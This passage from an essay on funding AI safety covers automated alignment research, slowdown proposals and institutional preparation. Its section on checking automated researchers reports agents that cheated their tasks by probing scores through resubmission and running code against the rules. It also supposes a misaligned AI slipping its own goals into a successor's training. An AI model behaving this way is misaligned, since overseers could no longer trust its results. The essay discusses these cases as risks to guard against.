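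A second Anthropic experiment, published in August, dealt with faults that matter in ordinary use. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, the agents found a method that also improved results on a test they had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

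Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the people closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

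### Who checks the automated researchers?

In the April experiment, the agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, though the task was to learn from the weak teacher. Some agents changed one answer at a time and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which let them work out the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others.

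People caught these tricks because they knew what an honest solution looked like. They may not know what one looks like when an AI designs the training for its own successor. A misaligned AI could propose a method that does well on every test people have but passes its own bad goals on to the successor, and people would approve the method because they have no other way to judge it.

Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to make cheating hard. A separate program scored each trained model, the agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code. They also chose faults that existing tests can measure, partly because an automated researcher is more dangerous where fallible human judgment is the only check. But no held-out test can show how a system will behave once it is too powerful to stop, which is the hardest question in alignment.

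Automated research is therefore most useful where answers are easy to check, and Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good tests. A billion dollars would pay for about 55,000 repeats of the April experiment, but far fewer alignment problems can be scored reliably. So donors can probably do more by paying people to write hidden tests, build monitors and try to break the methods that AI proposes.

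Funders may also want to keep some money to buy research done by AI later, when the systems are better. But the period in which AI is capable enough to help and not yet dangerous could be very short. AI companies also use their strongest models internally first, so outside funders might be unable to buy access to suitable models.

### Preparing institutions

Even perfectly aligned AI would leave people with many decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. As of early 2025, running a given model was getting about ten times cheaper each year, and the supply of chips to run models was growing 2.5-fold. If those trends continue, AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort.

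To show what that might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within a decade. The Manhattan Project starts three months before the bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within a day would have led to a much riskier course.

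MacAskill and Moorhouse call the decisions that matter most "grand challenges". Besides AI takeover and concentration of power, they list highly destructive technologies, ways to lock in one set of values, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, disruption to how society forms its beliefs, making good use of abundance, and unknown unknowns. Some of these are very strange. They estimate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. If a digital mind can be copied and restored from a backup, it isn't clear what would count as killing it.

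An obvious reply is to get alignment right and leave everything else to the superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems and offer a test, which comes down to three questions:

1. Will the problem arrive before aligned superintelligence does?
2. Will the chance to deal with it pass before then?
3. Could work done now bring superintelligent help sooner, improve it, or change who has it?

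A problem can wait if the answer to all three questions is no. For engineered pandemics, the answer to the first is yes. AI may help someone make a virus long before it can protect everybody, so stockpiles of protective equipment can't wait. For an agreement between rival countries to share power, the answer to the second is yes. Each side has a reason to sign while it might still lose the race, but the likely winner has much less reason once everyone knows who it is. For rules that stop officials from using good AI tools, the answer to the third is yes. The engineering of a solar farm in space can probably wait, because superintelligence would do it better and little would be lost in the meantime.

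The test is useful, but it excludes less than it seems to. Institutions are slow and early decisions set precedents in almost every field, so someone who wants to fund a project now can usually argue that it passes. The test also doesn't rank the problems that pass. Preparations can also conflict with each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries, so that no one can seize control of them all. But this would give inspectors more places to watch if countries later agreed to slow AI down.

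Chan and colleagues have a shorter list, written for governments, with three priorities.

AI companies use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them. To see what is happening, governments could require reports on how much research AI does and how people supervise it, and could place independent auditors inside the companies, much as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants.

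**Money should pay for ways to steer and slow an intelligence explosion.** Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period, prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres, and require companies to test automated researchers on isolated networks. They could also support neglected research with prizes or computing time. To reduce the risk of war, countries could report incidents to one another and rehearse a crisis in war games.

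**Preparing to adapt** includes emergency plans, medical defences against engineered viruses, safeguards on how governments use AI, and access to good AI for citizens who want to challenge its misuse.

Donors can't pass the laws that most of these measures need, but they can pay for the auditors' methods, the war games and the research on verification, so that these are ready if a government decides to act. Chan and colleagues want governments to make these preparations now and put them into effect only as evidence accumulates. This answers much of the worry about acting too early, because an unused emergency plan costs little. They also warn that a badly written law might let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.

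### Buying time

People could also try to delay the explosion or slow it down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas reports that no incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

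Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying the training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay seems to have had little effect because only the training run stopped. Researchers kept finding better methods, so a run that starts six weeks late also starts from a better design. The delay may have done more good by moving staff to alignment and giving them time to work on it.

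*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a stronger measure, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version. In terms of the growth models, the wait lengthens the generation time of the feedback loop but doesn't stop it, because researchers can still use the previous model.

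| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
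| 60–90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent evidence. They point out that Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

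Longer delays require more companies to take part. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem.

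The AI Futures Project would go furthest, proposing to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Every year of delay means more deaths of that kind, and anyone who supports a slowdown has to believe that the reduction in risk outweighs them.

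Other critics doubt that the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't think an earlier warning from the company was "a genuine call to slow down". The November delay is some evidence against his view because it was costly, but it was also brief and entirely under Anthropic's control. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not one-off decisions.

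No donor could afford to pay an AI company to delay its work, but donors can fund campaigns, diplomacy, and research on verification, such as ways to prove how a data centre is using its chips. The case for this funding depends on the tools working, governments agreeing to a delay, and people using the extra time well. But verification research is cheap compared with what it might make possible, and governments would have little reason to trust an agreement without it.

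### What if AI is a normal technology?

All of these plans are based on the possibility that AI could soon transform the world very quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use them. Adoption is slow because people have to change habits, jobs and laws. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads like this, society will have time to correct its mistakes.

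Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore fund resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm from any source. A model can't detect whether a polite email it writes is part of a fraud, so they think the best defences are often outside the model, for example in email filters. They also argue that concentrating control of AI, as some safety plans would, makes society more fragile.

Their account of adoption is convincing for hospitals, schools and courts, but weaker for AI research. Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI in under a year and a half because it makes the tool, uses it and writes its own rules. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few such companies while other organizations were still deciding what to buy.

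Reducing present harms is worth funding whatever happens later. Coefficient Giving offers $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is at most about 3% of what it expects to spend on AI safety this year. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would think the proportions are badly wrong.

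Supporters of the two views have reason to fund more of the same projects than they sometimes suggest. Better cybersecurity, early detection of new viruses and independent measurement of AI are useful whether AI changes the world in three years or thirty. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far in 2026, and people can see the value of that work without believing in superintelligence.

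### How the date and speed change the mix

The right mix depends on when AI takes over its own development and how fast things move after that.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Within about three years** | Tools for pausing and verification, security, auditors inside companies, emergency plans | Automated safety research and tests to check it, defences against misuse, rules on government use of AI |
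| **After ten years or more** | Training researchers, basic alignment research, treaties, money saved for later | Resilience, better institutions, present harms |

If takeoff is fast, money is better spent on things that will be ready before it starts. Training new researchers is less valuable if the intelligence explosion comes soon, because a student who starts a doctorate now may finish too late.

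Nobody knows which of these cases is the real one, but a donor can still compare projects. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that emergency preparation does 10 units of good if the explosion comes within three years and 1 unit if it comes later, while training researchers does 1 unit if it comes soon and 6 if it comes later. With p as the probability that it comes soon, the two are equally good when:

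10p + (1 − p) = p + 6(1 − p)

The solution is p = 5/14, or about 36%. A donor who puts the chance of an early explosion above that should give the next dollar to emergency preparation, even if a later date still seems more probable. As the best emergency projects get funded, each further dollar there achieves less, so a large funder should normally pay for both. Coefficient Giving does roughly this. One team plans for transformative AI within a few years, and the others hedge across different dates.

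The estimate of p matters so much here that measuring AI progress is worth a lot of money. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years. That is about 7% of one year's AI safety budget, and Epoch's findings could change how donors spend the rest.
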